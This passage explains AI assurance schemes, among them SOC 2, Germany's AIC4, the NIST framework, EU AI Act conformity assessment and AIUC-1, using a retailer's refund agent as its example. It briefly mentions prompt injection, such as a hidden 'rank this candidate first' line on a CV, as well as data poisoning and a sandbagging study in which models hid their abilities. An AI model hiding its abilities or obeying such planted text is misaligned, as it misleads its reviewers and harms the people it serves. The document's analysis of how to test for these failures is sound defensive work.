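An accountant's report can come closer to answering the insurer's question because the parties choose its subject. Under ISAE 3000, the subject could be the refund agent's behaviour, the controls around it or the retailer's change procedure. In an attestation engagement, the accountant might check the retailer's own statement that, between April and September, staff approved every refund that brought the total refunded on an order above £200.

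Before accepting the job, the accountant has to decide whether the criteria are suitable. ISAE 3000 lists five characteristics:

- Relevance: the criteria help the insurer to decide. The agent's average reply time would not.
- Completeness: they leave out nothing that could reasonably change that decision, such as refunds paid as gift cards.
- Reliability: different accountants would reach much the same result. "The agent behaves responsibly" fails here.
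- Neutrality: they are free from bias. A pass mark that counts only the kinds of fraud the agent already catches is not neutral.
- Understandability: the insurer can tell what a pass means.

The criteria must also be available to readers, and the accountant must expect to find enough evidence. The report then identifies the subject, the criteria and the level of assurance, describes the work and any significant limitations, and gives the conclusion.

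ISAE 3000 contains no criteria for AI, so the insurer can learn from a mention of the standard how the accountant worked, but not what the agent had to do. A report on 300 attempted frauds and a report on whether managers attended a training course could both comply with the standard.

In *Closing the AI trust gap* (July 2025), the accounting bodies CPA Canada and the AICPA argue that accountants should review AI. CPA Canada's press release for the paper, *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), cites the profession's established standards, its regulation and its experience of reviewing other technology. Both bodies represent people who would sell the service, and the release concedes that many firms were still exploring it. Accountants know how to weigh evidence, but that doesn't make them good at attacking a language model. ISAE 3000 allows them to use a specialist's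 work, but they must understand enough to evaluate it and they remain responsible for the conclusion.

### SOC 2 and its trust services criteria

A SOC 2 review doesn't require finding criteria, because the AICPA publishes a fixed set called the trust services criteria. A licensed accountant reports on whether a service company's controls meet them. The companies that obtain these reports usually run systems for other businesses, so the developer of the rented model is more likely to have one than the retailer. The developer refused the refund reviewer access to its security arrangements, but it may share a SOC 2 report with customers under a confidentiality agreement.

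A Type 1 report covers whether the company had designed suitable controls as of a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. Suppose an engineer at the developer switched off a login check for two hours in May. A Type 2 report for April to September might show this if the auditor tested the right records, but a Type 1 report dated 30 September would not. *Enterprise procurement, cleared*, a page by the compliance vendor Nexurion, advises many companies to go straight to Type 2.

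The criteria fall into five categories, and only security is required. In late October 2026 the AICPA published a draft that would replace the current 2017 criteria. Fitzgerald (2026) compares the two versions in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, written for Secureframe, which sells compliance software. The table combines her counts with a question that a business renting a model might ask about each category.

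| Category | Criteria now | Criteria proposed | Question about the rented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 33 | 20 | Can an intruder get into the service? |
| Availability | 3 | 4 | Will it work during the January returns? |
| Processing integrity | 5 | 5 | Does it process requests completely and accurately? |
| Confidentiality | 2 | 3 | Does the developer protect and delete business data? |
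| Privacy | 18 | 18 | Does it handle customers' personal data properly? |
| Total | 61 | 50 | |

Processing integrity is the SOC 2 category closest to robustness. Schellman, an audit firm, considers it very relevant to AI systems because it can cover wrong outputs caused by hallucinations or data poisoning, but reports that it is one of the categories companies include least often. A buyer who receives a SOC 2 report on an AI service should first check which categories it covers, since it may cover only security matters such as logins and servers.

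### AI in the SOC 2 draft

The draft criteria would bring AI into SOC 2, but the AICPA has not yet adopted them. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the new material covers AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and automated decisions. Comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, the criteria will apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier. In November, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) reported a parallel consultation on how companies describe the system under review.

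The AI material is written as "points of focus", which suggest what an auditor might consider under a criterion. Fitzgerald cites a count that found AI language in 17 of the 50 proposed criteria. For example, prompt injection appears under access controls, and other companies' models appear under vendor management. But a company doesn't have to address every point. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under the current rule, the auditor and the company decide whether the controls meet the criterion as a whole. A company could therefore get a clean report under the new criteria without anyone having attacked its model. According to the draft, guidance on applying the criteria to AI is still being developed.

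The draft also increases the number of criteria for change management from one to three, a less conspicuous change that may help buyers of AI more. Fitzgerald reads this as a sign of more specific expectations about how companies authorise, test and approve changes. Stricter rules of this kind might have caught the refund agent's untested gift-card tool. Separately, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA has joined an insurance start-up in offering a certification for AI systems and agents.

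### Germany's AIC4 catalogue

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, unrelated to BSI Group) had already combined technical and organisational criteria in one scheme. In 2019 it set up a centre to coordinate test criteria, methods and tools for AI auditors, and one of the first results was BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021).

AIC4 covers seven areas: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. It extends C5, BSI's catalogue for cloud security, which supplies the general controls, such as those on staff, suppliers and software changes. According to BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, the AI criteria cover development, testing and monitoring of the live service, and auditors can report on them much as they do on C5.

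The provider describes its service and controls, and an independent auditor checks them against the criteria, either at one date or over a period. The robustness criteria require the provider to test its models against attacks and respond to what it finds. The auditor examines those tests, so one report can include both a result, such as the share of attacks that succeeded, and a record of what the engineers did about it. However, the auditor does not have to design new attacks, so a provider could still do well if its testers tried only obvious ones.

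BSI designed the catalogue for services that use standard machine learning methods and improve by learning from training data. A refund agent built on a rented language model fits this description poorly, because the retailer changes the agent's behaviour mainly by rewriting its instructions. The catalogue also predates widespread concern about prompt injection.

BSI's page for AIC4 still lists the February 2021 edition. BSI foresees a revision that would address gaps such as federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data. BSI has since updated C5, the parent catalogue. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* dates the new edition to 7 April 2026, and heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* confirms that it replaces the 2020 edition.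 A provider that wants an AIC4 report now has to agree with its auditor on which edition of C5 applies.

The two catalogues also differ in legal weight. German healthcare has required a C5 Type 2 report since July 2025 (Rödl & Partner, 2025), which gives cloud providers a reason to pay for one. BSI has also published AI catalogues for particular sectors. usd AG's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* describes the one for finance, which turns requirements of the EU AI Act into a testing framework and links procedural questions with technical tests of robustness, data quality and security. The finance catalogue is closer to a combined review than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, but it applies only to banks and similar firms.

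### The NIST framework as a source of criteria

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificate for it. It has four functions. Govern deals with responsibility and culture, Map with the setting in which people use a system, Measure with tests, and Manage with the response to risks. NIST divides these into 72 subcategories, each of which states a desired outcome.

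Under one subcategory of Measure, an organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI system. A reviewer can't test the refund agent against that subcategory alone, because an afternoon of gentle testing and a three-week attack might both count as an evaluation. The reviewer has to add a method, a version and a pass mark. The result might resemble criterion 1, that the agent pays none of 300 false claims. The framework is most useful for finding topics that the parties have forgotten. Readers learn very little from a report that calls a system "NIST compliant" without giving the added criteria.

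Politics can also change the framework's contents. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A reviewer who borrows criteria from the framework should therefore name the edition and copy the wording into the report.

### The schemes compared

The insurer can use the table to check what kind of document it has received.

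| Scheme | Object examined | Technical testing required | Evidence period | Output | Who vouches for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system, within a stated scope | The organisation chooses its own tests, and the certifier checks the process | Audits at intervals over three years | Certificate | An accreditation body, if the certifier has accreditation |
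| ISAE 3000 | Whatever the parties agree | Whatever the criteria and the level of assurance call for | A date or a period | Report with a conclusion | The accountant's professional body or regulator |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The design of a service company's controls | No attacks on models | One date | Accountant's report | US state boards of accountancy and AICPA peer review |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The design and operation of those controls | Tests of controls; tests of models only if the company's controls include them | Often six or twelve months | Accountant's report with tests and results | As for Type 1 |
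| AIC4 | An AI cloud service and the controls around it | The provider tests its models, and the auditor checks those tests | A date or a period | Attestation report | As for ISAE 3000 |
| NIST framework | Whatever the user applies it to | Calls for measurement but sets no pass mark | None | None | Nobody |

None of these schemes requires the outside reviewer to attack the system. An ISAE 3000 engagement can include such attacks if the parties write suitable criteria, and an insurer could adapt ISAE 3000 to its needs more easily than any other document in the table.

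The last column also needs some care because accreditation is often optional, so a company can buy an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a body that no accreditor has checked. Accountants need a licence, but the dispute over Delve and the profession's own worries about hurried reports suggest that a licence doesn't guarantee careful work. One accountant quoted in the Journal of Accountancy thinks that when firms ignore the standards, colleagues should report them to their state board. That depends on somebody noticing, and a client pleased with a quick, clean report has little reason to complain.

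### Do certificates give false comfort?

Critics of management-system certificates fear that buyers will mistake them for evaluations of products. The certificate looks official, and a procurement officer with 40 vendors to approve may check only that it exists. The certified company pays the certifier, picks the scope and chooses most of the controls. The company itself may also become complacent. The Journal of Accountancy similarly warns that a poor SOC report can leave a company unaware of its own weaknesses.

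The standards bodies can reply that they never promised to judge products. ISO/IEC make the more modest claim that a conforming organisation "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability". BSI Group presents the standard as a foundation that supplies what most regulations expect, including documented risk assessments and human oversight. ISO/IEC 42006 is partly a response to doubts about the certifiers, since it bars them from consulting for clients and regulates how long audits last.

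This reply is right about the wording of the standards but does little about how people use the certificates. BSI Group's marketing makes the misunderstanding more likely. *BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) describes the aim as partly "reassuring stakeholders that systems are being developed responsibly", which a hurried buyer could easily take to mean that the systems are safe.

A certificate can be useful evidence without being strong enough to replace testing. Suppose that 70 of every 100 certified retailers have refund agents that would pass the insurer's tests, compared with 50 of every 100 uncertified ones. These figures are invented, and the true difference could be larger or close to zero. Given these figures, the insurer would be right to prefer certified retailers, but if it relied on the certificate and skipped the tests, 30 of every 100 agents it insured would be ones that would have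 failed.

The certificate is more useful for predicting what happens after a test. The refund agent changes every couple of weeks, so the insurer needs some reason to believe that staff will test the next version properly, and a working management system provides one. To judge whether the system works, the insurer should ask for the scope statement, the statement of applicability and the latest internal audit findings. If the retailer will send only the certificate, the insurer can't tell whether it covers the refund agent.

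## Certifying AI products and agents

Two newer schemes certify an AI product instead of the organisation behind it. The EU AI Act will require a conformity assessment before a provider sells or starts using an AI system it classes as high-risk. AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard for AI agents, and its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also has an interest in insuring them.

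The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that ranks job applicants but not software that decides refunds. A vendor of hiring software in the EU will therefore have to comply with the Act, while the retailer could seek an AIUC-1 certificate for its refund agent.

### Who needs a notified body

A notified body is an outside reviewer that an EU country has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Many high-risk systems won't need one. The table is based on the European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments.

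| Type of system | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | Recognising faces at a distance, inferring emotions from a voice | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant standards and chooses to assess itself; otherwise a notified body |
| Other uses on the Act's list | Hiring, exam grading, credit scoring | The provider |
| Products that already have EU safety laws | Medical devices, toys, lifts | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, which may be a notified body |

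The standards in the first row are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The Commission can also write "common specifications" for the same purpose. If neither exists, a vendor whose software infers callers' moods from their voices has to use a notified body. Once a suitable standard is available, the vendor can apply it and do its own assessment, so delays in writing standards lead to more outside review of biometric systems.

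The vendor of hiring software assesses itself whether or not standards exist. It checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the software as the documents describe. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, this is a first-party review. A claim that hiring software has "passed an EU conformity assessment" therefore tells an employer only the vendor's judgment of its own product. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

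The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified in July that adding a high-risk AI component to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep that option if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

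### Annex VII step by step

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure for a notified body. Suppose the vendor of the mood-detection software applies.

1. The vendor submits the documents on its quality management system, a list of the AI systems it covers and the technical documentation for each. It also declares that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.
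2. The notified body judges the quality management system against Article 17 of the Act, which covers subjects such as testing, data management, incident reporting and managers' responsibilities.
3. It examines the technical documentation for the software, including the vendor's test reports. Where relevant, the vendor must give it full access to the training, validation and testing data, as far as the task requires.
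4. It may ask the vendor for more evidence or further tests. If the vendor's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must run adequate tests itself.
5. It may examine the model, including its parameters, only if this is necessary, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it gives reasons for the request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.
6. It issues a certificate that identifies the software and states the conclusions and any conditions, or refuses and explains why. If the training data broke the rules, the vendor has to retrain the software before it applies again.
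7. It audits the vendor periodically to check that the quality management system is still working. The vendor must let it visit the premises where development takes place, and the notified body may test the certified software again.

The quality management system and the software get separate decisions, so a well-run vendor can still fail on its product. But nobody outside the company has to test the software if the notified body is satisfied with the vendor's own tests. The result then depends on how well the notified body can spot a weak test. Suppose the vendor reports 91 per cent accuracy on 2,000 recordings, nearly all of native speakers. A poor reviewer might miss the gap in the data and accept that figure instead of demanding tests on other accents.

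Annex VII also grants access in an unusual order. The notified body can see the training data fairly early but the model's internals only as a last resort, whereas outside reviewers of frontier models can usually query the model but seldom see its training data. Restricting access to the internals protects trade secrets but makes hidden faults harder to find. In the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, further training was the most effective way to reveal abilities that a model was hiding. To try this, a notified body would first have to show that ordinary tests were insufficient, which is difficult when the model passes them.

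### What Article 15 requires

Under Article 15, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lives.

In the instructions for use, the provider must state how accurate the system is and which metrics it used. The hiring vendor might declare that its software agrees with experienced recruiters on 92 per cent of applications. An employer can compare that figure with its own results, although the recruiters used as the benchmark may be biased.

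To be robust, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Suggested methods include backup and fail-safe plans. For example, if the hiring software can't read a scanned CV, it could send the application to a recruiter instead of giving it a low score. Systems that keep learning after release need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later decisions.

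For cybersecurity, the system must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance. The attacks listed in the article include poisoning training data, poisoning pre-trained components and designing inputs to cause mistakes. An applicant who hides "rank this candidate first" in white text on a CV would be attempting the last of these.

Article 15 contains no pass marks, so a reviewer can't decide from its text whether 92 per cent accuracy is appropriate or how many attacks the software must withstand. The standards have to supply tests and thresholds, or at least a method for choosing them.

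The Omnibus leaves the wording of Article 15 unchanged but adds that a system counts as meeting the article's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The provider still has to show that the system is accurate and robust.

### New dates and late standards

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim of the delay was to give companies access to standards and guidance before they had to comply.

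The Omnibus blames late standards and national governments' slowness in setting up the authorities and the assessment system. The relevant draft standards are prEN 18286 for quality management and prEN 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness. Neither creates the presumption of conformity until the EU cites it in the Official Journal, so a provider should check there before relying on a standard.

A provider should also check what a notified body may assess. The Omnibus introduces a list of codes that define this scope. The mood-detection vendor would need a body with the code for emotion recognition and probably the one for signal and audio data. Agents are harder to classify because the list has one code for generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models, and another for emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". An agent built on a rented language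 model seems to fit both.

Notified bodies that already work under product laws can assess AI in those products before they obtain a designation under the AI Act, if their earlier approval covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028. This should ease a shortage of reviewers, but reviewers don't learn how to attack a language model by assessing lifts or pressure equipment.

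The Omnibus expands the work of these reviewers in one respect. Under the old text, assessing AI in a product included parts of the Annex VII examination of the documentation. The new text adds the assessment of the quality management system and the periodic audits that follow. The European Union calls this a technical correction, but it means a review of an AI component in a medical device, for example, will have to include governance evidence.

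Systems first sold before 2 December 2027 don't need an assessment until their design changes significantly. The hiring vendor, for example, could sell its first copy in November 2027 and keep selling the same design after that date. Providers and users of existing systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The amendments also address a problem the refund reviewer faced when the developer of the rented model refused access. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give the system's provider, and it can be fined if it doesn't. The hiring vendor will be able to use this rule, but the retailer won't because its refund agent is not high-risk.

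### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 has six domains, listed in an overview by Schellman, an audit firm that works with the scheme. The examples in the table apply these domains to the refund agent.

| Domain | Typical subject | Question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Leaks of personal or confidential data | Can one customer obtain another's address? |
| Security | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, unauthorised actions | Can a note in a courier's message trigger a refund? |
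| Safety | Harmful or out-of-scope outputs | Does it give a customer dangerous advice about a faulty heater? |
| Reliability | Invented facts, unsafe use of tools | Does it promise a refund that the policy doesn't allow? |
| Accountability | Logs, policies and named responsibilities | Who approved the last change? |
| Society | Large-scale misuse | Could somebody use it to help with a cyberattack? |

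The domains contain mandatory and optional requirements. One mandatory requirement, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, is that companies "appoint expert third-parties to evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every 3 months". It applies to agents that generate text or speech. The company should keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence, the tests' scope and methods, and the results. A buyer can ask for these records as well as the certificate. Certified companies may have adopted different optional requirements, so the buyer should also ask which ones the auditor checked.

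Outside testing is mandatory for security too. LatticeFlow AI, which sells evaluation software, says qualified third parties must test an agent's resistance to attacks, using a recognised classification of threats. ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds a certificate, also lists controls on what the agent can do and who can use it. Its summary of the safety domain includes tests before release and a way to pass high-risk outputs to a person for review.

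Some requirements are mainly about documents and disclosure. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* mentions logs, a transparency policy and model cards, which are short descriptions of a model's uses and limits. The company must also tell users they are dealing with AI. The retailer could comply by putting a notice at the top of the chat window. The notice would be useful to customers, but the insurer would learn nothing from it about false claims.

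The Cloud Security Alliance describes how a company obtains a certificate. AIUC first helps the company close any gaps, which can mean changing its policies, operating practices and software. AIUC then tests the agent for problems such as invented facts, prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. Finally, an independent auditor decides whether the evidence meets the standard.

According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), the tests involve thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and testers repeat them at least quarterly. Incidents are a sensible source because they show what has gone wrong in practice, but the retests by Nasr and colleagues showed that a list of past attacks is easier to defend against than a person who adapts. The insurer should therefore ask whether the testers could change tactics when an attack failed,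 and how many attempts they made.

Sensiba, an accounting firm that carries out AIUC-1 audits, reports that an accredited auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs as well as policies. For the refund agent, this review could confirm that the payment tool itself enforces the £200 cap, so that the limit doesn't depend only on the agent's instructions. Sensiba also calls AIUC-1 the most technically grounded certification available for agents, but the firm sells the audit, so its claim is hard to treat as neutral.

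The scheme is still young. Fieldguide announced its certificate in May 2026. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certificates to its public STAR Registry, and Sensiba (2026) became a fully accredited assessor in November. Two weeks later, Bramwell (2026) reported that the finance software company BlackLine called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" with a certificate. These announcements show that companies want the certificate. Determining whether it predicts fewer failures would require figures on later incidents for both certified and uncertified agents.

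### Pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint offering that *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes as combined assurance for AI agents. SOC 2 provides an accountant's report on a company's controls, and AIUC-1 adds requirements and tests for the agent. Bramwell reports that the two bodies call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

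"First" depends on the definition, since Germany's AIC4 catalogue had already combined technical and organisational criteria, though for cloud services and not for agents.

The pairing makes sense for the refund insurer. An AIUC-1 test might show that the agent resisted thousands of attacks in October, and a SOC 2 Type 2 report would help the insurer judge whether next month's change will get the same care.

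The insurer can combine the SOC 2 report and the AIUC-1 certificate only if they cover the same system. Suppose the report covers the retailer's main website and the certificate covers the refund agent. Even if both are accurate, the change controls in the SOC 2 report might not apply to the agent's instructions, which the customer service team edits in a separate tool. The insurer should compare the system descriptions, versions and dates, and check which SOC 2 categories the accountant covered.

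### A new model after certification

Suppose testers examine the refund agent on 15 January 2027, and the retailer receives its certificate. On 20 January the developer replaces the rented model. The next quarterly test is on 15 April, so the agent runs on an untested model for 85 days. At 3,000 claims a week, it decides about 36,000 claims in that time.

Quarterly retesting limits this problem but doesn't solve it. With annual tests, a changed model could go untested for almost a year. With quarterly tests, a model that changed on 20 January would still go untested until April. If the agent failed then, the retailer would learn that its customers had been using a weak version since January, and the insurer might already have paid for the losses.

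The records could also be out of date. The model card would still describe the old model, and the auditor's conclusions about the agent's configuration would refer to a component the retailer no longer uses. Rerunning the tests in April would not correct either record. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so a buyer comparing two certificates needs to know the edition as well as the date.

The insurer should therefore make its cover depend on the tested configuration. It could require the retailer to report a new model before customers use it, rerun the security and reliability tests immediately, and either return to the old model or lower the payment limit if the agent fails. The retailer can promise this only if its contract with the developer requires advance notice of model changes or lets it stay on a fixed version, because otherwise it may learn of a change only when its customers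 do.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, addressed to the Financial Stability Board, a body that coordinates financial regulators, supports deployment-specific conclusions and evidence that reviewers refresh. A conclusion about a particular deployment should lapse when the company replaces the underlying model. Buyers should check whether the terms of their certificate require this.

Under Annex VII, by contrast, a provider must tell the notified body in advance about any intended change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. A substantial modification always requires a new assessment, but a system that keeps learning may change without one in ways the provider specified and documented at the start.

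A rule tied to changes protects users sooner than a quarterly test, but it relies on the provider to recognise and report relevant changes. A rented model can change without the provider's knowledge, and the duty to report then begins only when the provider finds out. The provider also has to decide which changes are material, and if it reported every edit to be safe, the notified body might become a bottleneck. Hiring software has no notified body, so the vendor itself decides whether a change is substantial.

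### Can AIUC oversee its own scheme?

AIUC owns the standard, authorises the auditors, tests the agents and issues the certificates. Critics can object that an auditor who fails too many clients might lose AIUC's goodwill. AIUC also has an interest in selling insurance, and more certified companies could bring it more customers.

Insurance might make AIUC stricter, because an insurer loses money when a bad agent gets a certificate, but this depends on who pays the losses. In an invented example that leaves out premiums, AIUC earns £50,000 from certifying a weak agent that then causes £200,000 of insured losses. AIUC would be £150,000 worse off if it bore all the losses, but still £30,000 better off if other insurers bore 90 per cent of them. A buyer should therefore ask how much of the risk AIUC keeps.

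An insurer cares mainly about the losses it insures, even if it bears all of them itself. A refund agent that wrongly refuses honest customers may never lead to a claim on a fraud policy. AIUC's financial interest would do little to protect those customers, so they have to rely on the standard and the auditor.

AIUC's help before certification may be a bigger problem than the insurance. AIUC helps a company improve its policies and software, then tests the result. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers of AI management systems from combining advice and assessment in this way.

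AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board favours independent reviewers, so its scheme has an outside auditor. BSI Group, the British standards body, audits an applicant's governance, policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba writes the final audit report itself before AIUC issues the certificate. These firms have reputations to protect, and their other work gives them some independence from AIUC. But AIUC's response argues for independent review in general and doesn't explain why the owner of the standard should also choose the auditors, prepare the applicants and run the tests.

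AIUC could answer much of the criticism by separating these roles. An outside accreditation body could approve the auditors, and one firm could prepare each client while another tests it. AIUC could also publish how many applicants fail. Until then, the insurer should ask who advised the retailer, who tested the agent and what each of them earned from the result.

### Joining tests and records

| | Annex VII | AIUC-1 |
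|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The provider's management system and documentation | The agent's controls and behaviour |
| Outside technical tests | Required only if the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body | Required, with retests at least every quarter |
| Records examined | Quality management documents, technical documentation, test reports and, where relevant, data | Policies, production code, configuration and logs |
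| Access to model internals | A last resort, on a reasoned request | Not a standard part of the audit |
| Response to a new model | The provider reports it, and the notified body decides what to reassess | The next quarterly test covers it |
| Who approves the reviewers | National authorities | AIUC |
| Legal force | Required for some high-risk systems from December 2027 | Voluntary, unless a contract demands it |

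Under Annex VII, the same notified body that reviews a product's records can test the product if the records raise doubts. If the mood-detection vendor's documents show no tests on older callers, the reviewer can order such tests or run them. This makes good use of governance evidence, because the reviewer chooses what to test based on gaps in the documents. But a vendor whose documents are thorough and misleading may avoid outside tests altogether.

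AIUC-1 is stronger on this point because outsiders test every agent, however good its paperwork looks. Its weakness is that the work is divided. According to Schellman, AIUC runs the technical evaluations while the audit firm collects evidence and writes the report. Sensiba states that it combines the operational, legal, governance and technical evidence in one package and judges it against the standard. For that package to support a single conclusion, the auditor must confirm that the evidence all describes the same agent by matching the version in the test results with the one in the production logs. Without this check, a change such as the one from version 4.1 to 4.3 could go unnoticed.

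The refund insurer would get more from AIUC-1 than from Annex VII, because the main risk is an attacker and Annex VII doesn't guarantee a test attack by outsiders. For the mood-detection software, a notified body's right to examine the training data may matter more, because the most likely fault is that the vendor left a group of speakers out of the data.

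## Who may review, and when the law requires it

AIUC approves its own auditors, and national authorities approve notified bodies. For many other reviews of AI systems, the client can hire anyone, so readers of the report have to judge for themselves whether the reviewer was independent and knew enough to do the work.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish two kinds of independence. Reviewers are independent in fact if no outside interest affects their judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable, well-informed outsider would have no reason to doubt them. Suppose the refund reviewer's sister runs the retailer's customer service department. The reviewer may be fair, but the insurer can't know this and would be right to want somebody else. Another reviewer might have no visible tie to the retailer but privately hope for a job there. Rules can cover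 only what outsiders can check, so a reviewer who follows all of them may still be biased.

The most obvious threat is financial dependence on the client. If the retailer pays £60,000 for a review and the reviewing firm earns £300,000 a year, a fifth of the firm's income depends on one client. A firm that also sells advice to that client has more to lose. If a larger firm earns £60,000 from the review and £400,000 from redesigning the retailer's warehouse software, an unfavourable report puts £460,000 at risk, even though the firm's advisers did no work on the refund agent.

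A client can also get a favourable report without pressuring anyone. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, runs the tests and reports good results. If the major risks lie outside that scope, customers may mistake the report for a broader endorsement.

Letting a company both choose the reviewer and control publication is more dangerous than letting it do only one. Suppose the refund agent is weak, and any competent reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of missing the weakness. If the retailer secretly commissions five reviews, the chance that at least one is favourable is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent, assuming the reviewers' mistakes are independent. The retailer can then publish only that one. The insurer would never learn about the other four, even if all five reviewers were careful and honest.

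The usual remedies all have costs:

| Remedy | Threat it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing commercial ties and every review commissioned | Hidden conflicts and secret failed reviews | Readers have to judge how much each tie matters |
| Banning advice to review clients | Reviewers who judge their own work or fear losing other business | The client pays a second firm to learn the same system |
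| A cooling-off period before a reviewer may join the client | Hopes of a job | Specialists may avoid review work that restricts their careers |
| Letting somebody else choose and pay the reviewer | Dependence on the client | The new payer has interests of its own |
| An "auditor of auditors" that rechecks finished reviews | Careless or lenient reviewers | It needs the same scarce experts |

Disclosure is the least demanding remedy for conflicts of interest. Desai wants assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before they start and to document how they manage conflicts. This helps an insurer that can insist on a different firm, but it leaves the conflict in place for customers who can't.

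If the insurer chose and paid the reviewer, the reviewer would have less reason to please the retailer. But the insurer might welcome an unfavourable report that justifies a higher premium, and it has little reason to care about honest customers whose claims the agent refuses. A regulator could instead collect a levy from all the companies under review and assign the reviewers itself. That would remove most of the client's influence, though the work would depend on the regulator's budget and judgement.

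A body that oversees auditors can recheck a random sample of their reviews instead of all of them. If each review has a 10 per cent chance of selection, a firm that does inadequate work on all 20 of its reviews in a year has an 88 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked. If a recheck costs half as much as a review, this adds about 5 per cent to the total cost. AICPA peer reviewers already do something similar for accountants' SOC 2 work. However, rechecking requires the original evidence, so it may be impossible if a developer lets nobody copy its documents.

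### Why few bodies can do the whole job

An independent reviewer is of little use if they can't recognise a problem. According to Desai, technical evaluators understand how models behave and are attacked, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. Neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of review, but the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop frontier models, also reports that few outside organisations can assess these models rigorously and securely.

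The shortage extends to ordinary systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the British AI assurance market at more than 524 companies and an estimated 12,500 workers. Third-party firms are a relatively small part of that market, and providers struggle to find people with the full range of skills. Research conducted with the Alan Turing Institute for the roadmap found that technical roles in AI audit need deeper knowledge of complex systems, while governance roles need more leadership and strategy skills. Both need some knowledge of risk, regulation, ethics and the client's sector. Audit firms mostly train their own staff because relevant courses are expensive or have little practical use.

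A mixed team is the obvious answer, because its members could find problems that each might miss alone. In the refund review, a security specialist might discover that gift cards get round the £200 cap but accept an approval log without checking it. An accountant might notice the 60 hurried approvals but try only the simplest attacks on the agent.

They also have to combine their findings, since the insurer needs to know that hurried approvals weaken the £200 cap. The lead reviewer therefore has to understand both kinds of work well enough to question them, even if a subcontractor does one.

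### Routes to a trusted reviewer

An insurer that can't judge a reviewer's skills may rely on someone else's approval. The UK roadmap compares professional certification or registration, certification of review methods, and accreditation. The table adds licensing, which appears in American proposals.

| Route | Who or what gets approval | What approval tells a client | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
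| Professional certification | A person | The person has developed knowledge of a specific subject | Depends on good courses, which are scarce |
| Professional registration | A person | An authority has assessed the person's skills and experience against a professional standard | Somebody has to agree on the standard first |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | The reviewer uses a consistent method | Slow, costly and hard to update |
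| Accreditation | An organisation | An accreditation body has found it competent and impartial for a stated task | Few suitable standards exist |
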